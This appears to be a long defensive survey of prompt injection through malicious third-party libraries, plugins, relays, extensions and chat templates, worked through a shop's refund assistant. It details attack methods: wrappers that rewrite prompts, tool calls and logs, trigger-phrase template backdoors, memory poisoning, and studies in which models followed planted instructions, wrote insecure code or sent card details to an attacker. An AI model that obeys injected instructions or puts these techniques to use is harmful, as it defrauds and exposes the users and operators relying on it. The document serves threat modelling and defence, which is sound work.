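# Prompt injection by malicious third-party libraries and plugins: threat models and defences

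## How applications call a language model and why they trust third-party code

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most applications that use a model send text over the network to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model and returns text for the application to act on. Much of the code that sends, receives and acts on this text comes from third-party libraries, plugins, tools, templates and services.

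Such an application faces two security problems. Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that neither the application's owner nor its user authorised, and these instructions usually arrive in an email, a document or a web page. A software supply-chain attack means tampering with a component to reach everyone who installs it. A malicious library or plugin can combine the two, and the usual advice on prompt injection barely covers that case.

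Language model applications rely on a large amount of outside code. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and programs that use them. The applications' requirements files named 6,089 libraries, counting each version separately. Those libraries required 2,773 more, called transitive dependencies, which the developer did not choose but which are included because another package needs them. Dependency chains are longer in JavaScript. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) cites earlier research in which the average package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, relied on 79 other packages from 40 maintainers. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) counts 13,486 packages related to language models on npm and its Python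 counterpart, PyPI.

### One request from start to finish

A shop might have a support assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. A customer writes that her parcel never arrived and asks for her money back.

A user's message first passes through a chat widget and a web framework, and both are often third-party code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a retail site that loads its chat widget from an outside supplier. If an attacker compromises the supplier's code, the widget can silently send customers' prompts and session tokens to the attacker.

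The application then assembles the prompt. It starts with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and adds the customer's message. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest design, in which the developer writes a fixed sentence with a placeholder and the application pastes the user's words into it. Orchestration frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex provide ready-made templates and fill them in. To find the refund policy, a retrieval library searches the shop's documents and adds matching passages to the prompt, so document loaders and database clients also handle text that ends up there.

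The prompt also includes tool descriptions, although developers may think of them as configuration. A tool is a function that the application offers to the model, and its description consists of a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema for the arguments. OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, according to its developer guide *Function calling*. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* places them before the developer's system prompt. Whoever writes a plugin's description can therefore add text to the part of the prompt that carries the most authority.

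A client library, usually the provider's own, attaches the API key and sends the request using networking and encryption libraries. Some applications send requests through a relay, a service between the application and the provider that has access to requests and responses in plain text.

The response contains ordinary text, a tool call or both. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, here perhaps a refund function with an order number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own", so the application has to parse the call, find the function and run it. Libraries often take over this step too. Anthropic's client library, for example, includes a Tool Runner that does it automatically (*Handle tool calls*). *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traced the same step through LangChain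 and LlamaIndex. Both frameworks look up the function the model named and call it with the model's arguments, by default without checking whether anyone authorised those values.

Finally, the application sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result, and repeats the cycle until a response contains no tool calls. A program that runs such a loop is an agent. One customer question can pass through the same libraries many times, and every tool result adds new text. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's side, so the application's libraries don't execute them, but the text of the web page still enters the prompt.

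### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) puts the problem in one expression. Let *p* be the developer's prompt, *d* the data and *F* the model. The application computes

*F*(*p* ‖ *d*),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. An attacker who writes *d* can put instructions in it, and the model receives them in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's.

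Databases have a similar weakness. If an application pastes user input into a query in the database language SQL, the input can contain commands. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same remedy for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no separate channel for values. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely prevented.

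Providers wrap each part of a prompt in tags that give its role (system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning) and train models to rank the roles. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the role a model internally assigned to text depended on the text's style and hardly at all on its tag. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier over the model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. Only the tags differed, so the probe could learn only their effect. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags.

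The same team gave an agent shell access and a local file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. A plain fake user command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to 56–70%. In a related test, rewording the forged reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

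These rates are for models up to GPT-5, and OpenAI's guide already uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples, so they are a poor estimate for an application in use today. The low rates for plain commands also show that training helps against familiar attacks. The warning about tags should still apply, unless newer models represent roles differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

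### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who gives the model instructions that the application's owner has not authorised. For example, a user might tell a shop's chat assistant to ignore its instructions and print them. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested this form of attack on 36 commercial applications, and it worked on 31. Their attacker used only the public interface and had no knowledge of the applications' prompts or structure.

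In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text where the application will later fetch it, rather than entering it into the application directly. An innocent user then triggers the attack. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in his CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve him. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had previously assumed that the person prompting the model was also the attacker. With retrieval, that assumption no longer holds, because anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can supply part of the prompt. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser and followed instructions there that the user could not see. Their list of possible carriers included code imported from public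 repositories, which a code-completion model would read as context.

Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison accurately describes how completely an attacker can take over the model's behaviour, but it is misleading if taken literally. Injected text works only through the model's output and what the application does with that output, whereas library code can act directly.

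### Why an imported package has the application's full rights

An operating system gives permissions to users and processes, and does not normally distinguish between the libraries inside one process. Because an application loads a library into its own process, the library can do whatever the application can do.

Importing a Python module runs all the code in it, as PyVideo's *Importing module runs code* explains, so a malicious package can act before the application calls any of its functions. The documentation site Python Security warns that an attacker who can run arbitrary Python code has basically full access to the system. It also advises against building a sandbox within CPython, the standard interpreter, because the attack surface is too large, so untrusted code has to be isolated from outside Python.

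The Node.js project, which maintains the usual runtime for JavaScript on servers, makes the same assumption in its threat model. It trusts the code that Node.js is asked to run, including every dependency from npm, so it does not count a malicious module as a vulnerability in Node.js. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* quotes the project as saying that this code "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". The project's 2018 notice *Meltdown and Spectre* also states that the runtime does not separate pieces of code running within it, so packages have no protection from one another.

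Cornelissen and Balliu give the example of rate-map, a tiny package that converts a number between 0 and 1 to a given range. A compromised version, 1.0.3, used the file-system functions of Node.js to alter another package, dl-tar, while the program was running, which broke the installer for the programming language PureScript. The package didn't need access to files to scale a number, but it had that access because the program using it did. In the shop's assistant, a library that formats dates could likewise read the customer's messages, the provider's API key and the credentials for the payment service.

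### Trust boundaries, trusted computing bases and confused deputies

A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, and whatever crosses it needs checking. Mellafe Zuvic draws one around the agent's runtime and its tools, and leaves the model outside as an untrusted parser of text that an attacker may have written. A tool call from the model therefore has to cross the boundary, while the framework and its dependencies don't because they are already inside.

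A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that must behave correctly for its security to hold. Cornelissen and Balliu's NodeShield restricts what each JavaScript package may do. It assumes that nobody has compromised Node.js, the package manager, the registry, the generator of the component list or NodeShield's own supply chain, so these form its trusted computing base. An ordinary application has no such restrictions, so its trusted computing base includes every library in the process, even those that no developer on the team has heard of.

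A confused deputy is a component that someone tricks into using authority that person lacks. For example, a support ticket might claim that refunds for an order must go to a new account. If the shop's assistant has access to the payment service and acts on the claim, it sends the money to the ticket's author. David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce the risk and limit the damage with a model. A malicious library running in the same process as the assistant doesn't need to trick it, because the library can use the payment credentials directly.

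### Content attackers and code attackers

The difference between these two routes to the same refund matters for every defence. A content attacker can place text where the model will read it but cannot run code in the application, whereas a code attacker has code running inside the application or on its machine.

Most research on prompt injection assumes an attacker who controls only the content a model reads. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes the usual adversary as one who has compromised a third-party data source that the application consults. Mellafe Zuvic states that his adversary "controls content, not code" and cannot modify the framework, the tools or the policy that governs them. He extends his argument to models with a hidden backdoor, because a manipulated model and a misled one both propose tool calls, which the application can check before running them. His argument does not cover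 a malicious library, which can run a tool without proposing a call. Cornelissen and Balliu instead assume an attacker who controls any number of packages in the application, but their threat model does not include a language model.

In the notation above, a content attacker writes all or part of *d*. A code attacker can also rewrite *p*, replace the output of *F*, or skip the model and call the refund function directly. Delimiters around *d* don't stop a code attacker, who can edit the string after the application has inserted them. A code attacker also has an advantage in timing, because a library can read each request as it happens and wait for one worth altering. *Beware EviLLM* calls injection through data sources opportunistic and static, because the attacker has to write the text before knowing what the user will ask. That is somewhat too strong, since Greshake and colleagues showed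 that an injected instruction can make the model fetch further instructions from the attacker's server.

A plugin is an add-on that gives the model a new function or source of information. It always contributes text, through its description and results, and may also contribute code, depending on where it runs. An MCP server, a program that offers tools through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol, lets its author supply only text if it runs on the author's own machines, but both text and code if the user installs it locally. Skills, the packages of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, sometimes include scripts as well as text. Even a skill without scripts may lead to code execution. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes skills whose wording steers a coding agent towards the attacker's package, which can run the attacker's code once someone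 installs it.

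## Listing the components and placing the attacker

A team needs a list of the application's components and a diagram of where each one runs to work out which could run code against the application and which could only supply text to its model. The team can then mark who is able to write each part of the prompt and the response, list what an attacker would want, and treat each component in turn as malicious.

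### The example application

Suppose the shop's support assistant runs as a single process on the shop's own server. It reads tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds through a payment service. The refund function takes an order number, an amount and, for customers whose card has expired, a new account to pay. The payment service limits each refund made with the assistant's key to £100. For larger refunds, a member of staff reads the assistant's summary of the case and approves the refund from a separate account.

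The assistant uses four third-party components:

- An orchestration library in the process assembles the prompts and runs the tools that the model requests.
- A telemetry library, also in the process, records requests and errors and sends them to a monitoring service.
- A ticket plugin reads and answers tickets. It is an MCP server in its own container, with a token for the helpdesk system but no payment key.
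- A relay, which another company runs, forwards requests to the model provider so that the shop can switch between models.

Both libraries have dependencies of their own, which the shop's developers have probably never looked at.

### Listing the components

The best starting point is the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the package manager installed. A handwritten requirements file often leaves out transitive dependencies, which made up almost a third of the libraries Ma and colleagues counted.

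A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the same kind. *LLM05*, an older entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) list of risks, recommends keeping a signed SBOM to prevent tampering with deployed packages. It also warned that SBOMs did not then cover models or datasets. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* therefore recommends a model bill of materials as well. An application that runs an open model needs one because a model repository can include code that executes when the model loads, and a small add-on called an adapter can change the model's behaviour without altering its original weights. The shop doesn't need one because it uses a hosted model.

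The list of components also has to include the text they add to prompts. The same survey lists prompt templates hidden inside packages among the weak points of the supply chain, and *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) also counts templates and orchestration frameworks as part of that chain. A package list shows that the orchestration library is present, but not that it adds three paragraphs of instructions to every prompt. Finding those instructions requires printing a complete request and tracing each passage back to the component that added it.

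Several components will not appear in any lockfile, including the relay, remote MCP servers, skills and the chat widget that the shop's website loads from a supplier. Browser extensions on staff computers also belong on the list. *Beware EviLLM* names a malicious extension as one way for an attacker to get between a user and a model.

The list also goes out of date while the application runs. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04*, a security vendor's glossary entry, points out that agents load tools, prompts and other agents at run time, so a static SBOM can't catch a poisoned one. *SOK*, an academic taxonomy of attacks on agents' supply chains, makes a similar argument about dependencies an agent chooses during inference. For the shop, this means saving the tool descriptions the ticket plugin sends at each start, because its author can change them without releasing a new package.

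Each entry in the inventory should list the component's publisher and version, where and when its code runs, which credentials it can reach, and which text it adds to the prompt.

### Following the data

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, provide a useful notation for the diagram. A user sends a query *P*<sub>U</sub>. The application extracts the relevant part, *f*(*P*<sub>U</sub>), looks it up in a database to get *g*(*f*(*P*<sub>U</sub>)), and combines the two into the prompt that it sends to the model:

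*P*<sub>A</sub> = α(*P*<sub>U</sub>, *g*(*f*(*P*<sub>U</sub>))).

When the model responds, a function β turns the raw response into the reply that the user sees.

In the shop's assistant, the customer writes *P*<sub>U</sub>, though the chat widget could alter it on the way. The ticket plugin supplies much of *g*, and the orchestration library computes α and β. The relay handles *P*<sub>A</sub> after the application assembles it and the response before β changes it. The telemetry library has no role in the formula, but it can alter any of these values because it runs in the same process. The notation leaves out the agent's loop, in which the result of every tool call becomes part of the next prompt. Anyone who can write a result can therefore write part of a prompt, including customers whose tickets an honest plugin fetches.

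Jiang and colleagues also explain why tampering along this path is hard to notice. The provider never sees the user's original query, so it can't tell whether *P*<sub>A</sub> distorts it. The user can't tell whether a strange answer came from the model or the application, because she never sees the raw response.

The list of assets has to include everything the model can reach. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an article for the security firm NCC Group (nccdavid, 2024), lists the secrets in a model's prompt and training data, the model itself, the APIs it can call and the computing power it uses. It recommends treating the model as a potential threat actor and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have. The shop would list its customers' messages and addresses, the payment key, the provider's API key, the helpdesk token, the money that refunds can move, and the logs an investigator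 would need after an attack.

The team then assumes that one component is malicious and the others are not, works through the consequences, and repeats this for each component. This includes components with good reputations, since an attacker may later take over the publisher's account. If one publisher maintains several components, the team should treat them as a single attacker.

### What each position can read and write

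The table shows what a malicious component can do by default in each of five positions, without a sandbox or any other added protection.

| Position | System prompt | User data | Tool definitions | Response | Tool-call arguments | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the process | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Uses every credential the process holds |
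| Code run at install or build time | Reads and writes copies in source files | Only by planting code that runs later | Reads and writes copies in source files | Only by planting code that runs later | Only by planting code that runs later | Uses those on the developer's or build machine |
| Separate plugin | Adds its description, can't read the rest | Reads what its calls contain, writes its results | Writes its own | Influences it through text | Reads those sent to it, influences others through text | Uses its own |
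| Relay | Reads and writes | Reads and writes whatever a request contains | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Uses the provider key if the client sends it |
| Template or configuration file | Writes the part it supplies | No direct access | Writes any it contains | Influences it through text | Influences them through text | None directly |

The first row applies equally to both of the shop's libraries, although the telemetry library only needs to count requests.

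Install-time code runs before the application starts, so it has no customers to spy on. But it can plant code in the application's files or in another package, and that code will have a library's access when the application starts.

The row for plugins assumes that a plugin runs in a separate process that can't open the application's files. If the shop ran the ticket plugin under the same user account as the assistant, with no container, the plugin might be able to read the payment key from a settings file, and it would have nearly the same access as a library.

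The relay never receives the payment key because the application has no reason to send it. But the relay can write a refund call into the response, and the application will use the key to carry out that call.

A template contributes only text, so its author is a content attacker unless the template engine can execute code. A configuration file may be more dangerous than it looks, because an attacker could change one line, the model provider's address, and route every request through his own relay.

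"Influences" in the table means that the model may refuse. A component that writes the response doesn't have this problem.

### Whether an attacker who runs code needs prompt injection

One objection is that an attacker who already runs code in the application can steal its keys and call its functions, so he gains nothing by manipulating a language model. NVIDIA and OpenAI have discussed the same question about packages that leave instructions for coding agents.

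The answer depends on two sets. Let *R* be the actions that a component can take directly, without the model, and let *M* be the actions that the model's output can cause. A component that tampers with prompts or responses can reach at most *R* ∪ *M*, so the power it gains is

*M* \ *R*,

meaning the actions in *M* that are not in *R*. If there are none, the objection is correct about power, although tampering might still make the attack harder to detect or to remove.

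To fill in *M*, the team can start with nccdavid's list of what the model can reach, then add whatever people and other programs do after reading its output. In nccdavid's first scenario, the model can reach more than an ordinary user can. It compares financial records and can read several customers' data at once, while the user interface blocks such access. A user who manipulates the model can therefore obtain records they could not request directly.

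Tampering gives the ticket plugin's author more power. The author's code runs on the shop's server, but only inside the plugin's container. *R* consists of reading, changing and answering tickets. *M* also includes order lookups and refunds, because the application carries out the model's tool calls using its own credentials. A malicious plugin could return a ticket with an added claim that the customer's card has expired and that £90 should go to a new account. If the model acts on this claim, the application sends the money. The plugin's code could not have done this, so the objection fails even though the attacker was already running code.

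The telemetry library, by contrast, doesn't need prompt injection to make small refunds. It can read the payment key from the process's memory and refund £90 to any account, so this refund is in both *M* and *R*. Using the key would be simpler for the attacker, and the shop should worry about that first.

The attacker might still prefer to go through the model. A refund the library issues directly will appear in the payment service's records with no matching tool call in the provider's or relay's logs, and anyone who compares the two could notice. If the library instead adds the false claim to a ticket before the model reads it, the records show a ticket, a model's request and a refund in the normal order. The refund also travels over a connection the application makes every day, so a rule limiting which addresses the process can contact would not stop it.

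Tampering can also outlast the library if the assistant keeps notes between conversations, because an instruction planted in those notes will still be there after the shop removes the package. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an attack called MINJA that planted entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. A library running in the agent's process can write to the memory directly, without persuading the agent to save the entry.

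Larger refunds change the result for the telemetry library. The payment service would reject a £900 refund from the assistant's key, so that action is outside *R*. But the library can rewrite the summary that a member of staff reads before approving a refund of that size. If she approves it, the tampering has produced a refund that the stolen key could not.

The objection is therefore strongest for an application with no internal barriers. If the shop moves the payment key into a separate service, it removes refunds from the telemetry library's *R*. This helps, but *M* stays the same unless the new service also checks what the model asks for. Isolating the key also gives attackers more reason to tamper with the model's input and output, so the shop has to restrict both *R* and *M*.

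### The insider in the 2023 model

Jiang and colleagues treat the application as one party between an honest user and an honest model provider. An "insider" is either a malicious developer or someone who has taken over an honest developer's application, for example through unpatched software or stolen credentials. Jiang and colleagues don't mention libraries, but a malicious library in the application's process has the same access to messages as their insider. An "outsider" can only poison the database that the application consults, and so is a content attacker.

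They tested both on a shopping assistant that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, users asked for help choosing between two products, and the insider wanted the answer to favour one of them. Without an attack, human reviewers found bias in 2% of GPT-3.5's answers and none of GPT-4's. Altering the user's query raised the rates to 62% and 99%, and altering the system prompt raised them to 97% and 100%. The insider could also wait for the response and send it back to the model with instructions to slant it, which worked in 83% and 80% of cases. The rates were lower when the team used GPT-3.5 as the judge. For GPT-4 with an altered system prompt, the rate was 81% instead of 100%.

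The insider had only a small advantage over the outsider in a test of making the assistant produce toxic text. Altering the system prompt succeeded every time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Poisoning the database with subtly toxic material succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 100% on GPT-4.

These results are old, and they measure how readily the models follow instructions more than what the attacker can do. An insider who controls β can replace the answer with any text, so a biased answer was already in *R*. Using the model means he doesn't have to write a plausible answer to each question himself. The experiments did not include tool calls, where the difference between *R* and *M* matters more.

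The team's defence, called Shield, is a new provider-side interface. The user signs her query and a session number with a private key, and the application must pass the signed query along with its own prompt. Shield verifies the signature, then prompts the model to compare the query with *P*<sub>A</sub> and report any manipulation. If the model detects none, it answers *P*<sub>A</sub>. Otherwise it answers the user's query alone. The application then submits its edited reply, the model compares this with the raw response, and Shield signs whichever version it accepts so that the user can verify it.

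With GPT-4, Shield detected every altered query and system prompt in the bias test and 99% of the attempts to slant a finished response. With GPT-3.5, it detected only 71% of those attempts. The signatures provide a firmer guarantee than the comparison. A library can't change a signed query unnoticed, but an honest application has to add text to it, and only the model can judge whether the addition is legitimate. The model also reads the attacker's text when it makes this judgement.

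Shield also needs a safe place for the user's key. If the shop's chat widget holds the key, whoever compromises the widget can sign a false query. Shield protects only the integrity of messages, so the telemetry library could still read every ticket, and it could use the payment key without sending the model anything.

### STRIDE tables in *LLM in the Middle*

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) applies it to four designs: the development of a chatbot's model, a chatbot on a user's device, a cloud application and an agent. It scores each threat from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

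Their tables describe supply-chain attacks mostly as impersonation. During development, the threat of an attacker posing as a software vendor or open-source contributor scores 8.9. In the cloud application, the threat of an attacker impersonating the application, for instance through a supply-chain attack, scores 4.6, and the equivalent threat to the agent scores 5.0. Only the development entry includes elevation of privilege.

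The telemetry library is part of the assistant and sends requests with the assistant's real credentials, so there is no false identity to detect, and "impersonation" describes it poorly. The harms behind the 4.6 are manipulation of the model, theft of sensitive information and degraded service, which leaves out the shop's main loss, a fraudulent payment. Moia and colleagues' general list of threats has a similar gap. It places attacks through model dependencies and fake plugins in the development stage, and lists exploitation of a running system's dependencies only as a way to steal data. The tables for running systems do refer back to the development threats, but a reader would have to know to look there.

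STRIDE remains useful if the team applies it to each component instead of to the whole application. Asking about repudiation is particularly helpful for the telemetry library because the library writes some of the logs that the shop would use to investigate it.

### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST

OWASP has separate lists of security risks for language model applications and for agents. The current list for applications is based on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third and supply-chain risk fourth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A malicious library is a supply-chain risk by origin, but its effects may fall under any of the first three categories. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more access or freedom to act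 than it needs, corresponds to an *M* that is too large.

The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, extended the usual concern with code flaws and dependencies to third-party models and data. A scanner that looks for known flaws may report nothing wrong with a malicious library, because the library's harmful behaviour is deliberate rather than an accident that an attacker has to find and exploit.

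The list for agents fits the shop's assistant better. OWASP (2025) included a category for agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities, ASI04, in response to incidents in which attackers poisoned components at run time. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, a security auditor's guide, describes it as covering any third-party tool, data source, connector or runtime dependency that is malicious, compromised or impersonated. Both the telemetry library and the ticket plugin would qualify. However, the category's main example is an impersonated MCP server, and the label doesn't show that only one of the shop's two components can read the payment key. The consequences of an attack by either component could also fall under other categories, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse.

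MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of the tactics, techniques and procedures that attackers use against AI systems. A catalogue like this lists a compromised software supply chain as a way in and prompt injection as a separate technique, so a team has to connect the two itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, organised around confidentiality, integrity, availability and misuse. Moia and colleagues cite NIST as their source for attacks through model dependencies, which suggests that a malicious library would fit in the NIST taxonomy. They consider both frameworks valuable for standardising terms but think they cover too little of the systems built around a model.

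Chu comes closer to describing the attacker's position by dividing an agent into seven layers, including memory, tool execution and the surrounding ecosystem, where supply-chain attacks belong. He also sorts attacks by how long they take to appear, from a single model call to several sessions, which helps classify poisoned notes that remain after a package is removed. He presents a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. The telemetry library, however, spans several layers, because it can edit the prompt, the assistant's memory and the tool call from the same place. A filter that inspects only the ticket plugin's descriptions would detect none of these edits.

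## A malicious library inside the application's process

The shop's telemetry library has a legitimate reason to handle every prompt. When the assistant starts, the library replaces the client library's function for sending requests to the model with its own function, known as a wrapper. The wrapper copies the prompt, calls the original function, copies the response and returns it to the application. The rest of the code still calls the function by its usual name. Python and JavaScript let one piece of code replace another's functions while a program is running. Monitoring tools commonly work this way because it saves developers from editing every call.

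A malicious library can use the same wrapper to change messages as well as copy them. A reviewer who notices that a monitoring library wraps the client has no reason to be suspicious. Chu lists several ways such code can get into an agent, including a package whose name resembles a popular one, a stolen maintainer account and a malicious update to a legitimate package.

### What the library can do during one request

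The library can start stealing data before the first customer arrives, because many applications keep their keys in environment variables and load the system prompt and tool definitions into memory at startup. The library still has to get this material off the server, but the shop already expects a telemetry library to send data to a monitoring service. If the attacker controls that service, the library can send the stolen keys along with the error reports.

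The library can also change the provider's address in the client's settings, so that each request and the provider key pass through the attacker's relay. The attacker can then change methods without publishing a new version of the package. However, the redirection creates traffic to an unfamiliar address, which egress control could block.

If the library relies on its wrapper instead, it receives each request while the messages are still separate items with their roles attached. It can add a sentence to the system message, reword a tool's description or insert a message that the application never wrote. It could also leave the system message alone and alter a ticket or a retrieved document. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the client encrypts the request only after the wrapper has finished. The provider receives a well-formed request with a valid key.

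When the model's response arrives, the malicious library can change the account number in a refund call, add a call that the model never requested, or replace a refusal with an agreement. The orchestration library then executes whatever calls it receives.

The library can edit the application's logs directly, but it may not have to. Suppose the shop adds a legitimate logger that also wraps the client, so one wrapper encloses the other. If the malicious wrapper is inside the logger's, the logger records the prompt before the attacker changes it. If the malicious wrapper is outside, the logger records the model's actual response, but the application acts on a different one. A library that installs a wrapper on each side of the logger's can hide both kinds of change.

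An investigator therefore needs a record that the process can't alter, such as the relay's log or the provider's.

| Change | Must the model comply? | What an outside record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the system prompt | Yes | The added text and the model's response to it |
| Edited ticket or document | Yes | Text that differs from the stored original |
| Redirected client | Only if the attacker leaves the answer to the model | A connection to an unfamiliar address |
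| Altered response or tool call | No | A response that doesn't match what the application did |
| Altered log entry | No | The exchange as it took place |

### Changing the prompt and changing the response

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, divide a model's response into two parts,

*r* = (*x*, *c*),

where *x* is the text that a person reads and *c* is the structured part that the agent executes, such as a tool call. The agent runs *c* without checking that the model produced it.

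If an attacker changes the prompt, the model computes a new *c* and may follow the planted instruction, ignore it or warn the user. Replacing *c* with the attacker's own *c*′ avoids this uncertainty, because the agent executes *c*′ regardless of the model's output. Only a check outside the model can then stop the action. In the shop example, the payment service's £100 limit would still apply.

*Beware EviLLM* demonstrates an attack of each kind against people who use ChatGPT to write code. In the first, the attacker logs in to the victim's account with stolen credentials and fills in Custom Instructions, a setting that adds standing text to every prompt. In tests on GPT-4o in January 2025, the model's behaviour depended on the flaw the attacker wanted. It wrote some kinds of insecure code without any attack, and it followed an instruction to use encryption keys that were too short. It ignored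 an instruction to write unsafe database queries and wrote safe ones, but the researchers got round this by supplying a faulty function for cleaning up input, which the model included in its code. In other cases it complied but warned the user. The researchers disguised one such warning by telling the model to call SQL injection "banana overload".

The second attack uses a malicious browser extension that doesn't change ChatGPT's prompt or answer. The extension sends a copy of the prompt to the attacker's server, where a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, writes an insecure version of the code. The user sees ChatGPT's answer, but when she presses the button to copy the code, the extension puts the insecure version on her clipboard. The attacker still needs a model that will write insecure code, but he can choose and run that model himself, so ChatGPT's safeguards don't prevent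 the attack.

Twenty-one people with programming experience each completed two coding tasks under one of these attacks. Seven of the eight with altered Custom Instructions submitted code containing both planted flaws, as did ten of the thirteen with the extension. Only two participants reported anything odd. One submitted clean code, but thought the strange text on his clipboard was left over from an earlier participant. The groups are too small to show which attack works better, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the extension's design should work equally well against a newer model, because it never asks that model to do anything wrong.

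The extension runs on the user's computer rather than in an application's process, and the compromised chat widget from the retail example in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* similarly runs in each customer's browser. The widget can change what a customer asks and what she reads in reply, perhaps adding a request to re-enter her card number, but it can't reach the payment key or alter a tool call on the shop's server. The same survey links compromised plugins and dependencies to two entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, CWE-829 (running functionality from an untrusted source) and CWE-494 (downloading code without checking its integrity). A widget that the page fetches on every visit can involve both weaknesses, and updating the shop's server won't remove the widget.

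An attacker who can change the model's responses may still prefer to change its prompts. If the model complies, it tailors its answer to each conversation, and the application's action matches a response the model really produced. The evidence of tampering is then in the prompt, and the added text also increases the number of input tokens billed.

### Chat templates that come with a model

The shop uses a hosted model, so the provider turns the shop's list of messages into the single text that the model reads. If the shop ran an open model on its own server, a chat template would do this instead. A chat template is a small program, usually written in the template language Jinja2, that adds the role markers and joins the messages. GGUF, a common file format for compressed open models, stores the template in the same file as the model's weights. Volunteers, rather than the original developers,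 often produce these files.

A malicious template can change a prompt even if every library in the application is honest. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, took existing GGUF files, left the weights alone and added fewer than ten lines to the template. Let *T*(*m*) be the prompt that the original template makes from a conversation *m*. The altered template *T*′ looks for a trigger phrase in the latest user message:

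*T*′(*m*) = π ‖ *T*(*m*) if the message contains the trigger, and *T*(*m*) otherwise,

where π is the attacker's instruction. It goes ahead of the developer's own system prompt. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so ordinary testing finds nothing. The attacker chooses a phrase that his intended victims are likely to use anyway.

A properly restricted template engine doesn't let a template open files or contact other computers. In 2024 a researcher reported a flaw in one popular engine, llama-cpp-python, that let templates run arbitrary code. The repair stopped this, but a template can still tamper with the prompt because templates are meant to add text to it. The template's author also still has two advantages over other content attackers. He can make his instruction depend on the user's message and put it in the most authoritative part of the prompt.

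Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. In one test, they asked factual questions and used "please answer precisely" as the trigger. They compared the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase, to separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the wording. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when they used the altered template with the trigger, and changed by less than two percentage points on average in the other conditions. The wrong answers were plausible and fluent. In a second test, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web address. Models did so in 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when hidden in a comment and 67% when encoded. No model produced the address without the trigger.

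The same method worked on agents. A browser agent with an altered model bought two items from a mock shop, and the attack was triggered when the card-number fields appeared at the checkout. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the team's server, then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

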